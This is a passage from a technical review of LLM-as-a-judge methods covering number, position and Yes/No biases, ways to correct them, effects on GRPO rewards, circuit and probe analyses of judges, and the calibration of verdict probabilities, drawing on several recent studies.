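The measure counts mismatches but doesn't record their direction, so it can't separate a pull towards high numbers from confusion about an unfamiliar scale. GPT-4o-mini was slightly less consistent across two reversed runs than across two normal ones (87% compared with 90%), but that difference explains little of its 25-point loss.

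### Favourite numbers

Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, measure a model's number preferences by asking it to pick a number at random. They average the probabilities over ten such prompts, and use the result $P_{\text{random}}$ to correct the judge's score probabilities:

$$\tilde{P}(v) \propto \frac{P(v)}{P_{\text{random}}(v)^{\lambda}}$$

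The exponent $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. The earlier judge gave probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 to the scores 3, 4 and 5. If its random picks had probabilities of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, then with $\lambda = 1$, dividing the first set by the second gives 0.4, 2.0 and 0.8, which rescale to 0.125, 0.625 and 0.25. The expected score falls from 4.3 to about 4.13.

The experiments used five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B and Prometheus-7B tended to pick the highest numbers, while Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-7B tended to pick 1. Adding the judging instructions to the random-number prompt changed these tendencies and usually improved the correction. The table compares the correction based on this longer prompt with an older method, which estimates a model's bias toward certain numbers from a content-free input such as "N/A". The figures are Spearman correlations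 with human scores, averaged over the five models.

| Task | No correction | Content-free input | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness of chatbot responses | 0.130 | 0.156 | 0.138 |
| Coherence of summaries | 0.344 | 0.368 | 0.380 |
| Sentence similarity | 0.619 | 0.681 | 0.715 |
| Sentence relatedness | 0.563 | 0.628 | 0.617 |

Most of the gain on sentence similarity came from Llama-3.1-8B, which rose from 0.07 to 0.47. No other model gained more than 0.06. The random-number correction barely helped on helpfulness, the task closest to a training reward. Most of the judges gave too many 3s there but seldom picked 3 as a random number, so the correction made a score of 3 even more likely. The correction also needs some human-scored examples to set $\lambda$.

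### The letter or the position?

An apparent position bias in an A/B comparison may be a preference for the letter. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) separated the two effects on exam questions in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*. For each option letter, they measured how often a model chose the correct answer when that answer carried the letter. For GPT-3.5-turbo on the MMLU exam, the standard deviation across letters was 5.5 percentage points. Shuffling the letters without moving the answers only reduced it to 5.1, while removing the letters reduced it to 1.0, so the letters were the main cause. Some of the other 19 models, such as Llama-30B, still had a marked position bias without letters.

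Newer studies of judges mostly measure both effects together, by swapping two responses and counting how often the same slot wins twice. A judge that guessed at random would pick the same slot twice half the time. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), judges that had no tie option did so at rates from 24% (GPT-OSS-120B) to 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1). *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of differently worded responses that met the same requirements. The same slot won twice in 58 of 60 pairs for Llama-3.1-8B, but in only 5 of 60 for Qwen2.5-32B, which called ties more often. Stronger judges can still favor one slot. Of the eight judges in *LLMAdBench* (2026), only GPT-5.4 showed no clear overall preference for "Version A" or "Version B" in either test condition.

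The choice of labels can change the size of the slot effect. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on about 610 pairs from JudgeBench, where one response is objectively correct. The same slot won in both orders for 51% of pairs labelled X and Y, 70% labelled A and B, and 78% labelled 1 and 2. For these figures, the judge could continue writing whenever it didn't begin with a verdict. When the verdict was instead the label with the higher probability at the first token, the figures rose to 73%, 85% and 91%, because this method nearly always favoured the first response when the judge hadn't begun with a verdict.

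### Yes or No?

There is no general lean towards Yes or No. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, reports a lean towards "No" in English, but the comparison behind it is flawed. Five models answered questions about legal texts in several forms, including "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" For both questions, Braun compares the number of "No" answers with the number of times the model chose "void" when offered "valid" or "void". But "No" to the second question means *valid*, so those answers should be compared with the number of times the model chose "valid".

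A fairer test pools the answers to the two opposite questions. A consistent model answers Yes to exactly one of them, so half its answers should be Yes. In Braun's English data, the share of Yes answers was 60% to 65% for four of the models and 49% for GPT-4o. If anything, this suggests a lean towards Yes, although some models may have misread "disagree".

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separates several sources of bias in ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models. The models answered moral dilemmas rather than judging responses. Huang reversed each question, swapped the printed order of the answers, and ran a separate test with neutral labels such as A and B. On a scale from −1 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a pull of 0.70 towards the word "No" and 0.21 towards the last option. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning showed almost no pull towards either word,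 but with neutral labels it had a pull of 0.42 towards affirming what the question proposed. In a Yes/No question, the word "Yes" and the affirmative verdict always go together, so a pull towards one can hide a pull away from the other.

Other work also finds biases in both directions. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) tested 56 models and found a response bias that was smaller, but still present, in more capable models.

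### Removing a lean

Suppose that a judge truly prefers response X to response Y by 0.49 in log-odds. It also has a pull of 0.6 towards the first position and 0.3 towards the letter A. Four calls give these results:

| Position and letter of X | Log-odds for X | Probability of X |
|---|---|---|
| First, A | 1.39 | 0.80 |
| First, B | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Second, A | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| Second, B | −0.41 | 0.40 |

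The usual order swap uses the top and bottom rows. Averaging their log-odds cancels both leans and gives 0.49, a probability of 0.62, but the size of each lean remains unknown. Averaging the probabilities instead gives 0.60, which is slightly too low. Changing only the letters uses the top two rows, and their average log-odds of 1.09 still includes the whole position lean.

Correcting for the prior avoids the second call for most pairs. In this example, the combined lean towards the first slot is 0.9 in log-odds, or a prior of 0.71 for A and 0.29 for B. Dividing 0.80 by 0.71 and 0.20 by 0.29, then rescaling, again gives 0.62 for X. Zheng and colleagues estimate the prior by reordering the options on a small sample of items, such as 5%, and apply it to the rest. With two options, this takes about 1.05 calls per item instead of 2. The prior can change between subjects, so they advise re-estimating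 it when the questions change.

A content-free prior takes even fewer calls, only one extra per prompt template, but it can measure the wrong thing. Usami and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B called a tie on all 40 pairs of identical ordinary responses but chose a winner on all 40 pairs of empty ones. Correcting for its lean on empty pairs would add a bias that it didn't show on ordinary duplicates. With Yes/No criteria, a low P(Yes) on a content-free input may also be a correct verdict rather than a lean towards No. For example, if the criterion is that the response states a dosage, "N/A" fails it.

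| Remedy | Calls per item | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Swap two responses | 2 | Position effects that depend on the content |
| Permute letters only | 2 | Position lean |
| Divide by an estimated prior | 1, plus estimation | Changes in the lean between items |
| Shuffle the list of scores | 3 to 5 | Preference for particular numbers |
| Average normal and reversed scales | 2 | Any pull that differs between directions |
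| Average opposite Yes/No questions | 2 | Misreadings of the reversed question |

None of these removes a preference for long or polished responses.

Part of the benefit of averaging comes from calling the judge more times. Xu and colleagues therefore compared ten different list orders with ten runs of one order. The varied orders gave a reliably higher correlation with human scores in 8 of 12 tests and a reliably lower one in none. For judges that benefited, three orders gave about two-thirds of the gain. Results for reversed scales are weaker. Kim and colleagues compared one normal and one reversed run with two normal runs. The mixed pair was reliably better in 4 of 20 settings and reliably worse in 2.

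### When GRPO cancels a lean

A bias toward one label has no effect under GRPO if it adds the same amount to every reward in a group. For example, if a judge adds 2 to the log-odds of Yes for every response to a prompt, rewards based on the logit difference produce the same advantages as they would without the bias. The bias can also differ between prompts without causing harm.

The same lean does have an effect with other readouts. In the earlier group, where P(Yes) was 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, adding 2 to the log-odds raises the probabilities to about 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.92. The order stays the same, but the advantages change from 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 to 1.24, 0.53, −0.34 and −1.44. With sampled verdicts, the chance that all four responses receive Yes, and so produce no update, rises from 30% to 83%. With greedy verdicts, a lean of 1 towards No turns four Yes verdicts into two Yes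 and two No.

On a numeric scale, a constant preference for one number can reverse the order of two responses. Suppose the judge splits its probability evenly between 3 and 5 for one response, and gives another response a 4 with probability 0.9 and a 5 with probability 0.1. Their expected scores are 4.0 and 4.1. If a number preference doubles the weight on 5 before rescaling, the scores become 4.33 and 4.18. The first response gains more because the judge's probability was more spread out. Huang's results fit this pattern. The leans were largest on dilemmas where the model was nearly undecided and vanished where it strongly favored one answer.

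In pairwise judging, a judge's constant lean toward one slot cancels out of log-odds rewards if every response in the group faces the same opponent from the same slot. If the slots vary, the lean raises the rewards of responses in the favored slot, as it did in the tournament run by Gondara and colleagues. For the same reason, all responses in a group should be judged with the same rubric order.

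A fixed order doesn't fully solve the problem, because in practice the bias varies from response to response. Xu and colleagues found that changing only the order of the score list changed the top-ranked response on 15% to 41% of prompts. If every response's score had shifted equally, the ranking would not have changed, except where rounding to whole scores created or broke a tie.

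## Why does the same judge decide differently when only the format changes?

One hypothesis is that a judge forms a single assessment of a response and loses part of it when turning it into a "3" or a "No". A better readout could then recover what was lost. Another hypothesis is that changing the format changes the question the judge is answering, so there is no single assessment to recover. *Evaluating the Consistency of LLM Evaluators* (2024) named the disagreement between formats inter-scale inconsistency. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) looked for its cause inside the models in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*.

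In the paper's opening example, Gemma-3-12B rates the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake as 3 out of 5, but answers "No" when asked whether they are similar. Both hypotheses fit this case. The model may have lost information while producing one of the answers, or both answers may reflect the same middling assessment, which is high enough for a 3 but too low for a "Yes".

### Tracing a judgment through the model

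A language model passes a prompt through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each token. These components output numbers called activations. A *circuit* is a small set of components and connections that accounts for one behavior.

Feldhus and colleagues traced circuits in five open-weight models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Gemma-3 and Llama-3.1 families. The models judged whether a sentence is grammatical (the CoLA dataset), whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), how similar two sentences are (STS-B), how positive a Yelp review is, and how helpful a chatbot response is (RewardBench). Every task had a 1–5 rating prompt and a classification prompt. Most classification prompts asked for Yes or No, but the one for MNLI asked for entailment,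 neutral or contradiction.

The researchers paired items with opposite correct labels and equal token counts, such as a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one. They called one the clean item and the other the corrupted item. For each connection, they estimated how much the expected score on the corrupted item would change if that connection carried its activation from the clean item:

$$\text{importance} = m\,(a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \nabla$$

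Here $a$ is the sending component's activation, $\nabla$ is the gradient of the expected score at the receiving component, and $m$ is +1 or −1, so that pairs pointing in opposite directions don't cancel. The estimate is linear, so one forward and one backward pass per pair cover every connection. Testing connections one at a time would be impractical, since Gemma-3-12B has about 1.46 million candidate connections on the grammar task alone.

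The paper calls the connections that matter for both prompts the *Latent Evaluator* and those that matter for only one prompt the *Task Formatter*. On the grammar task, Gemma-3-12B used 17 attention heads, of which 3 were shared, 9 served only ratings and 5 served only classification. The format-specific heads start at layer 6, while the shared heads are in layers 45 to 47, at the end of the network, so the heads aren't arranged with assessment first and formatting second. The Latent Evaluator also includes MLPs in earlier layers.

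### What the interventions support

To test whether a circuit is enough to produce the rating, Feldhus and colleagues ran the corrupted item and restored the clean activations of the $k$ most important connections. They measured the share of the gap in expected score that this closed:

$$\text{recovery}(k) = \frac{E_k - E_{\text{corrupted}}}{E_{\text{clean}} - E_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If the clean item scores 4.5, the corrupted item 1.5 and the patched run 4.2, recovery is 0.9. In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, 200 connections or fewer recovered nearly the whole gap, while random connections recovered almost nothing. Gemma-3-12B was the main exception, with recovery near zero on Yelp and RewardBench.

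The researchers next tested whether the shared part is specific to judging. Setting its output to zero cut Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on clinical knowledge questions from 78% to 48%, but removing an equally large random set of components cut it to 20%. Gemma-3-12B showed the opposite pattern, with accuracy falling to 18% without the shared part and to 56% without random components. Judgments collapsed when the researchers disabled the shared connections, but they did this by swapping in activations from the opposite item instead of zeros, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

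Feldhus and colleagues tested the hypothesis most directly by moving activations between formats. They recorded the shared components' activations on a rating prompt that received a high score, then inserted them into a classification prompt that would normally get a negative verdict. The table shows how often the verdict became positive. Asterisks mark results from 26 items or fewer.

| Model | Grammar | Entailment | Similarity | Yelp | RewardBench |
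|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100%* | 99% | 100% | 66% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 92%* | 4% | 5% | 31% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25%* | 4% | – | 0% | 22%* |
| Gemma-3-12B | 15% | 4% | 50% | 0% | 8%* |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0% | 1% | 97% | 1% | 5%* |

For Qwen2.5-7B, the result is strong evidence for a signal that both formats can use. But across all the models, the transfer changed most verdicts in only 7 of 24 combinations, and in 11 it changed fewer than one in ten. Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures to the format-specific parts. With three entailment labels, for example, the inserted signal may spread over several labels without raising any one enough to be chosen. Feldhus and colleagues acknowledge that a failed transfer could also mean that the shared components' activations are specific to the format.

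Another of their experiments favors that second reading. They averaged the differences between clean and corrupted activations into a single vector, doubled it and added it to the shared components. A vector from grammar ratings, a different task in the same format, raised Qwen2.5-7B's average similarity rating from 2.86 to 4.95. A vector from yes/no similarity verdicts, the same task in a different format, lowered it to 2.08. The yes/no vector also lowered Gemma-3-12B's ratings, barely moved those of the two larger models, and raised Llama's only from 3.04 to 3.47. Feldhus and colleagues again attribute this to the formatting stage. But the rating prompt's formatting stage worked with a vector from another task, so the shared components probably encode the judgment somewhat differently in each format.

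If the last step of a rating prompt lost much of the judgment, a rating read from the model's activations should also agree better with people than the final score does. Feldhus and colleagues compared the outputs with two such internal readouts. One is a *probe*, a small classifier or regression trained to predict a label from activations. The other is a single direction in one attention head, fitted to the model's own ratings without human labels. The table gives Spearman correlations with human labels, averaged over the five models.

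| Readout | Similarity | Yelp | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy rating | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| Expected score | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| Probe trained on human labels | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.37 |
| Single direction | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.39 |

The probe does best on similarity, but the ordinary expected score does best on the other two tasks. On these rating prompts, the output probabilities seem to contain most of the information the probe can find.

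### A probe on a small judge

The differences are far larger in Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They used Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to check responses against one rubric criterion at a time, with GPT-4o's verdicts as the reference. They compared three readouts of the same unmodified model:

- **Written verdict:** the judge writes its decision. The paper describes this as Yes or No, but the printed prompt asks for a boxed 1 or 0.
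- **Log-probability margin:** the logit difference between Yes and No, with any value above zero counting as Yes.
- **Probe:** a linear classifier reads the activations at the last token of the prompt and gives the probability that the response meets the criterion.

Xie and colleagues trained the probe on GPT-4o's labels. The written verdict and the margin used no labels at all.

PointRubric, the first of two test sets, has 1,042 general questions with four responses each. Its metric is accuracy, with mandatory criteria counting three times as much as the rest. The second, RaR-Science-Static, has 1,500 science questions with two responses each. Its metric is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for met and unmet criteria. F1 combines precision and recall. A judge that marks every criterion as met has an F1 of zero for unmet criteria, so its macro-F1 can't exceed 0.5.

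| Judge size | PointRubric: written | Margin | Probe | RaR-Science: written | Margin | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.370 | 0.582 | 0.802 | 0.413 | 0.433 | 0.793 |
| 1.7B | 0.518 | 0.766 | 0.875 | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 |
| 4B | 0.790 | 0.893 | 0.913 | 0.496 | 0.738 | 0.851 |
| 8B | 0.888 | 0.907 | 0.914 | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 |

On PointRubric, the margin beats the written verdict by 0.10 to 0.25 for the three smaller judges. At 8B, all three readouts are within 0.03 of each other. On the science questions, the margin barely helps the two smallest judges but adds 0.24 at 4B and 0.15 at 8B, and the probe does best at every size. The prompts differ, so the gap between the written verdict and the margin reflects their wording and labels as well as the readout.

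The 1.7B judge's written verdicts err mostly towards acceptance. On the science questions, it accepted an unmet criterion in 33.7% of all decisions and rejected a met one in only 4.2%. The probe's corresponding error rates were 6.7% and 9.0%, so much of its advantage over the written verdict may come from correcting this bias. Xie and colleagues chose the probe's decision threshold using labeled data but fixed the margin's at zero. A margin with a constant bias could rank responses correctly and still get a poor macro-F1, and under GRPO that bias would cancel out. Measuring AUROC, or fitting the margin's threshold to the same labels, would show how much of the gap between the probe and the margin remains.

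The science test may also favor the probe, which could gain accuracy by recognizing the source of each response, since one response to each question is the dataset's reference answer and the other comes from Qwen3-4B. When the researchers added responses from two other models without retraining the probe, its score fell from 0.835 to 0.741, still far above 0.424 for the margin and 0.394 for the written verdict.

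### Training a policy with the probe

Xie and colleagues then used the probe's probabilities, weighted by the rubric, as the reward for GRPO. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 1,600 science prompts with four responses per prompt. GPT-4o scored the resulting policies on 100 held-out prompts.

| Reward judge | Policy's rubric score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.232 | 0.170–0.301 |
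| 0.6B probe | 0.562 | 0.490–0.631 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.643 | 0.573–0.708 |
| 4B probe | 0.588 | 0.514–0.659 |
| 8B probe | 0.506 | 0.432–0.575 |
| 8B written verdict | 0.594 | 0.523–0.662 |

The probe reward clearly works, and the 1.7B version used 2.3 hours of judging time, compared with 25 for the 8B written judge. Its lead in quality, 0.643 against 0.594, is much less certain. The intervals overlap, and because each policy was trained only once, they account for the choice of test prompts but not for variation between training runs.

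The experiment doesn't isolate the readout either. *Xie and colleagues did not train any policy with the log-probability judge*, nor with a written verdict from the 1.7B model. The two leading reward judges differ in size, in readout and in access to GPT-4o's labels, and GPT-4o also graded the final policies. A probe trained to imitate the grader has an advantage that the written judge lacks. In a blind comparison, a human annotator preferred the 1.7B-probe policy to the starting model on 72 of 100 prompts and the starting model on 6. This confirms the improvement, but not the lead over the written judge's policy. (*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) also trains policies with a label-calibrated readout.)

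The 8B probe was the most accurate judge on the fixed science responses but trained the weakest of the five policies. Xie and colleagues examined eight groups of responses per judge from late in training. The 8B probe gave every response in its groups a reward above 0.95, with an average standard deviation within groups of 0.0005, compared with 0.032 for the 1.7B probe. They suggest that the larger probe's rewards varied too little to rank the responses. If the run normalized rewards by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO usually does, even these small differences would have produced sizable updates, and the problem would be noise rather than a missing signal. One response from the policy trained with the 8B probe repeated stray assistant prefixes, and GPT-4o scored it 0.

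### A hidden verdict or the labeler's standard?

One science criterion required the response to explain that nuclear fusion releases energy by converting mass. The response said only that stars turn hydrogen into helium through fusion. The 1.7B judge accepted it in its written verdict, while GPT-4o and the probe rejected it. The probe may have detected uncertainty in the judge that the written verdict didn't show, or it may have learned that GPT-4o rejects responses that name a topic without explaining it.

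Giving the written judge the same labels as the probe tests the second possibility. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.7B model on GPT-4o's verdicts, which raised its written accuracy on PointRubric from 0.518 to 0.902, above the probe's 0.875. On the science questions, fine-tuning raised its macro-F1 only to 0.708, well short of the probe's 0.835. The comparison puts the fine-tuned judge at a disadvantage, because it was trained to give verdicts on a whole rubric at once but tested on one criterion at a time. Even so, the labels account for a good part of the gap between the written judge and the probe.

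With only 100 training questions, the probe reached 0.805 on the science test, which suggests that the useful information was easy to extract. A probe trained on science rubrics also reached 0.718 on medical ones, compared with 0.782 for a probe trained on medicine. But GPT-4o labeled both subjects, so the probe could also have carried GPT-4o's labeling standard from one to the other. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem. Its probes on small models beat prompted scores by more than 20 F1 points on most tasks, but DeepSeek-V3 supplied both the training and test labels.

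A probe fitted without labels can't learn a labeler's standard. Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, built one by completing each comparison prompt twice, once with "Choice 1" as the better option and once with "Choice 2". They subtracted one set of activations from the other and found the direction along which these differences varied most. In all but one of their test cases, that direction agreed with the reference answers better than the model's own verdict probabilities did, even after averaging those over both orders. This is the best evidence that judges hold usable information missing from their verdicts. Adding labels improved the probes further, more for subjective text quality than for common-sense reasoning, as one would expect if part of the extra gain came from learning the raters'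 taste.

The hidden information may also be much simpler than a judgment of quality. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 judges on LLMBar's adversarial pairs, where the worse answer looks better on the surface. The judges' verdicts agreed with human labels 45.6% of the time, while probes on their activations reached 84.6%. Always choosing the shorter answer would have reached 79.9%. After the researchers removed the influence of length and other surface features, the probes still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. Some signal about quality therefore remained, but removing the surface features eliminated about half of the apparent gain.

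On JudgeBench, the probes scored 54.8% and the order-averaged verdicts 54.5%. Probes also didn't help consistently on two benchmarks where judges score one answer at a time against a rubric. On one, the correlation with human scores was −0.006 for the judges' own scores and 0.017 for the probes. On the other, the correlations were 0.013 and −0.053, respectively. These values are all close to zero, so neither readout tracked the human scores. Xie and colleagues found large gains on the same kind of task, but each of these two benchmarks had only 80 human scores, which is little data for training a probe.

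Mukherjee and Sitaram separate three claims: that activations contain information about the right answer, that changing activations changes the verdict, and that the judge used this information to reach its verdict. They find evidence for the first two and leave the third open. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), activations recorded before the verdict predicted which verdicts would change when the answers swapped places, but that study also doesn't show that the judges used this information.

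A probe is most likely to help when the judge's output probabilities are poor. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared probes with expected scores and P(Yes) on a wide range of benchmarks. Probes recovered useful signals from Qwen3-14B, whose expected scores were badly calibrated, and from Prometheus, a specialized judge that couldn't follow the prompts for the other two readouts. For judges with better probabilities, the expected score matched or beat the written rating without training labels.

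## Can the probabilities behind a verdict be trusted?

Verdict probabilities usually rank responses better than written verdicts do, but many of them are far too close to 0 or 1. A judge can rank well without being calibrated, or be calibrated without ranking well. A judge that gives every good response 0.99 and every bad one 0.97 ranks perfectly, but its probabilities for the bad responses are far too high. If 60% of responses are good, a judge that gives every response 0.6 is perfectly calibrated but can't rank them.

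### Reading the right tokens

A judge can express one verdict with several different tokens. "Yes", "YES" and " yes" with a leading space are usually separate entries in the vocabulary, so a readout has to add up their probabilities. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, use this formula:

$$P(\text{Yes}) = \frac{\sum_{t \in V_{\text{Yes}}} p(t)}{\sum_{t \in V_{\text{Yes}}} p(t) + \sum_{t \in V_{\text{No}}} p(t)}$$

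Here $V_{\text{Yes}}$ and $V_{\text{No}}$ are the sets of tokens that count as each verdict. Suppose "Yes" has probability 0.50, " yes" 0.15 and "YES" 0.07, while "No" has 0.05 and " no" 0.13. Pooling all five tokens gives a "Yes" probability of 0.72/0.90, or 0.80. Using only "Yes" and "No" gives 0.50/0.55, or 0.91.

Pooling can also include tokens that don't express the verdict. A simple rule that accepts anything starting with "no" matches 765 tokens in Gemma 3's vocabulary, including " not" and " November". In Gulati and Wunder's tests, switching to exact matching changed the AUROC by at most 0.0011, presumably because the extra tokens had almost no probability at that position. The extra tokens could matter more if the prompt lets the judge open with a phrase like "Not quite".

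The program also has to find the verdict's position in the output. In their study of judgment distributions, Wang and colleagues use the position that the answer format specifies. If the format doesn't specify one, they use the last position where the verdict tokens together have more than half the probability. When an open model judges without reasoning, they write the start of its answer themselves (for example, "Rating A:") so that the next token is the score.

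Scores that span several tokens cause a different problem. As Ji, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification*, explain, a model writes "3.8" as "3", "." and "8", so the probability of "3" covers every score from 3.0 to 3.9. The probability of the full score is a product:

$$P(3.8) = P(\text{"3"}) \times P(\text{"."} \mid \text{"3"}) \times P(\text{"8"} \mid \text{"3."})$$

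A 1–10 scale has the same problem if the tokenizer splits "10" into two digits, because the probability of "1" then covers both the worst score and the best. Ji and colleagues avoid this by allowing only whole numbers from 1 to 5 and using the expected score to get decimals.

Commercial interfaces often return only the 20 most probable tokens at each step. This hardly matters for Yes/No verdicts. When Gulati and Wunder imposed the same limit on their data, the AUROC changed by less than 0.0001, and neither verdict appeared in the top 20 for at most 7 of 4,883 answers. The limit causes a bigger problem when one verdict appears in the list and the other doesn't, because rescaling then gives the visible verdict a probability of exactly 1 and the logit difference becomes infinite. However, the missing verdict's probability can be no higher than that of the least probable token in the list.

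Some interfaces return no probabilities. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, had to run the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b through a second provider to get them. With the same prompts and greedy decoding, the two providers' verdicts matched in only 217 of 279 cases (78%). Switching providers to get probabilities can therefore change the verdicts too.

### The expected score beats the most likely one

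Wang and colleagues compared the mean of a judge's score distribution with its mode, the most likely score. Four judges had to identify the better response in pairs from RewardBench and MT-Bench. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 combinations of judge, prompt type and test set. The table shows RewardBench results for two judges that scored each response from 1 to 9 without reasoning first. A tie counts as half correct.

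| Judge | Accuracy, mode | Accuracy, mean | Squared error, mode | Squared error, mean | Pairs tied by the mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 88.0% | 0.118 | 0.102 | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 79.3% | 0.192 | 0.155 | 35% |

Almost all of the mean's gain in accuracy comes from breaking ties. On pairs that the mode tied, the mean chose the better response 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama. For GPT-4o, 17% of pairs were tied, so getting 72% of them right instead of 50% adds 3.7 points, nearly all of its 4.0-point improvement. The same calculation gives 6.7 of Llama's 7.1 points. A finer scale could not replace the mean, because even with 99 possible scores instead of 9, the mode still tied 20% of GPT-4o's pairs and 24% of Llama's.

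The mean also lowered the squared error, which depends on calibration as well as ranking. Accuracy and squared error don't always improve together. In another test, Llama compared two responses in both orders, each time reasoning before it chose one or called a tie. Combining the two written verdicts gave an accuracy of 56.7%. Adding the probabilities from both orders and then picking the most likely verdict raised accuracy to 73.1%, but it also raised the squared error from 0.240 to 0.265, because this method picked a winner in many cases where the two orders disagreed.

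### Verdict probabilities and internal signals

Gulati and Wunder had three open models solve problems from two mathematics datasets, GSM8K and the harder MATH, and then judge their own answers with Yes or No. They compared the written verdict and P(Yes) with a probe trained on activations from 32 attention heads, using thousands of answers labelled right or wrong. The first four number columns show AUROC. The last two show the share of all wrong answers that a reviewer would catch by checking the 5% of answers with the lowest scores.

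| Model and dataset | Written verdict | P(Yes) | Probe | Probe from the other dataset | Errors caught, P(Yes) | Errors caught, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, GSM8K | 0.703 | 0.848 | 0.879 | 0.808 | 26% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 0.582 | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.819 | 31% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 0.545 | 0.697 | 0.813 | 0.757 | 12% | 23% |
| Gemma-3-12B, MATH | 0.602 | 0.822 | 0.914 | 0.808 | 20% | 25% |
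| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 0.614 | 0.848 | 0.888 | 0.763 | 16% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 0.522 | 0.696 | 0.865 | 0.595 | 8% | 10% |

P(Yes) ranked answers far better than the written verdict in every row and required no extra computation. The probe usually ranked them better still, and it caught more errors in all six rows, including Qwen on GSM8K, where its AUROC was slightly lower. Gulati and Wunder show that AUROC reflects the average share of errors caught across all review budgets, from checking nothing to checking everything, so it can hide a difference among the lowest scores.

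The probe's advantage depended on labels from the same task. When trained on one dataset and tested on the other, it did worse than P(Yes) in five of six cases. The two datasets also used different numerical precision and length limits, so the change of subject may not be the only cause. The researchers also did not train a classifier on P(Yes) with the same labels, so the two methods were not compared on equal terms.

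Between 68% and 96% of the P(Yes) values were within 0.02 of 0 or 1. Values that close together can still rank answers. Gemma's 1,319 scores on GSM8K took 144 distinct values, and the differences between 0.990 and 0.999 were evidently informative.

Gulati and Wunder don't measure calibration, since their task depends only on order, but their figures for Llama on MATH show that its probabilities were badly calibrated. There, 68% of the probabilities were within 0.02 of 0 or 1. If they had been calibrated, Llama's verdicts would have been right at least 98% of the time on those answers and at least 50% of the time on the rest, or at least 83% overall. They were right only about 52% of the time, on a set where half the answers were wrong. The same probabilities still had an AUROC of 0.696.

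### What written reasoning does to the probabilities

If a judge writes a critique $r$ before its verdict $v$, the chance that it will reach a particular verdict is an average over all the critiques it might write:

$$P(v) = \sum_r P(r)\,P(v \mid r)$$

A single run produces one critique, so the readout gives only one $P(v \mid r)$. If the judge could just as easily have written a critique that argued for the other side, the verdict token's probability doesn't reflect that uncertainty, because it is computed after the critique is written.

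This explains why the score distributions in Wang and colleagues' tests narrowed after reasoning, which often reduced accuracy. When judges' scores were read as the mean of the distribution, judging without reasoning was more accurate in 30 of 40 cases. For Llama-3.1-8B scoring single responses on RewardBench, dropping the reasoning raised the mean's accuracy from 72.7% to 79.3%, but the mode's only from 69.6% to 72.2%. Reasoning therefore reduced accuracy mostly by removing information that only a probability readout could use.

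Reasoning did help most judges when they chose the better of two responses instead of scoring them. Prometheus-2-7B chose correctly on 75.4% of MT-Bench pairs with reasoning and 33.4% without it. But GPT-4o did better without reasoning on RewardBench, at 90.5% compared with 88.6%. All four judges date from 2024 or earlier and wrote only short explanations, so these results may not hold for models trained to reason at length.

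Xu's 2026 test of gpt-oss-120b found an even more extreme effect on the probabilities. The model checked claims against evidence and chose among four verdicts: the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, conflicts, or is insufficient. It had to write its reasoning before the verdict. Across 279 responses, the probability of the written verdict had a median of 1.000 and a minimum of 0.99998. In 57 cases the model chose "supports" or "refutes" although the dataset's label was "conflicting", and "conflicting" was not among the 20 most probable tokens in any of them. Xu concludes that the reasoning text determines the verdict and the verdict token only repeats it.

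The finding comes from one model, and the labels are open to dispute. Two people who independently labelled 20 of the claims agreed on only 10. But the judge's probabilities reflected no uncertainty, when disputed labels are a reason for them to reflect more.

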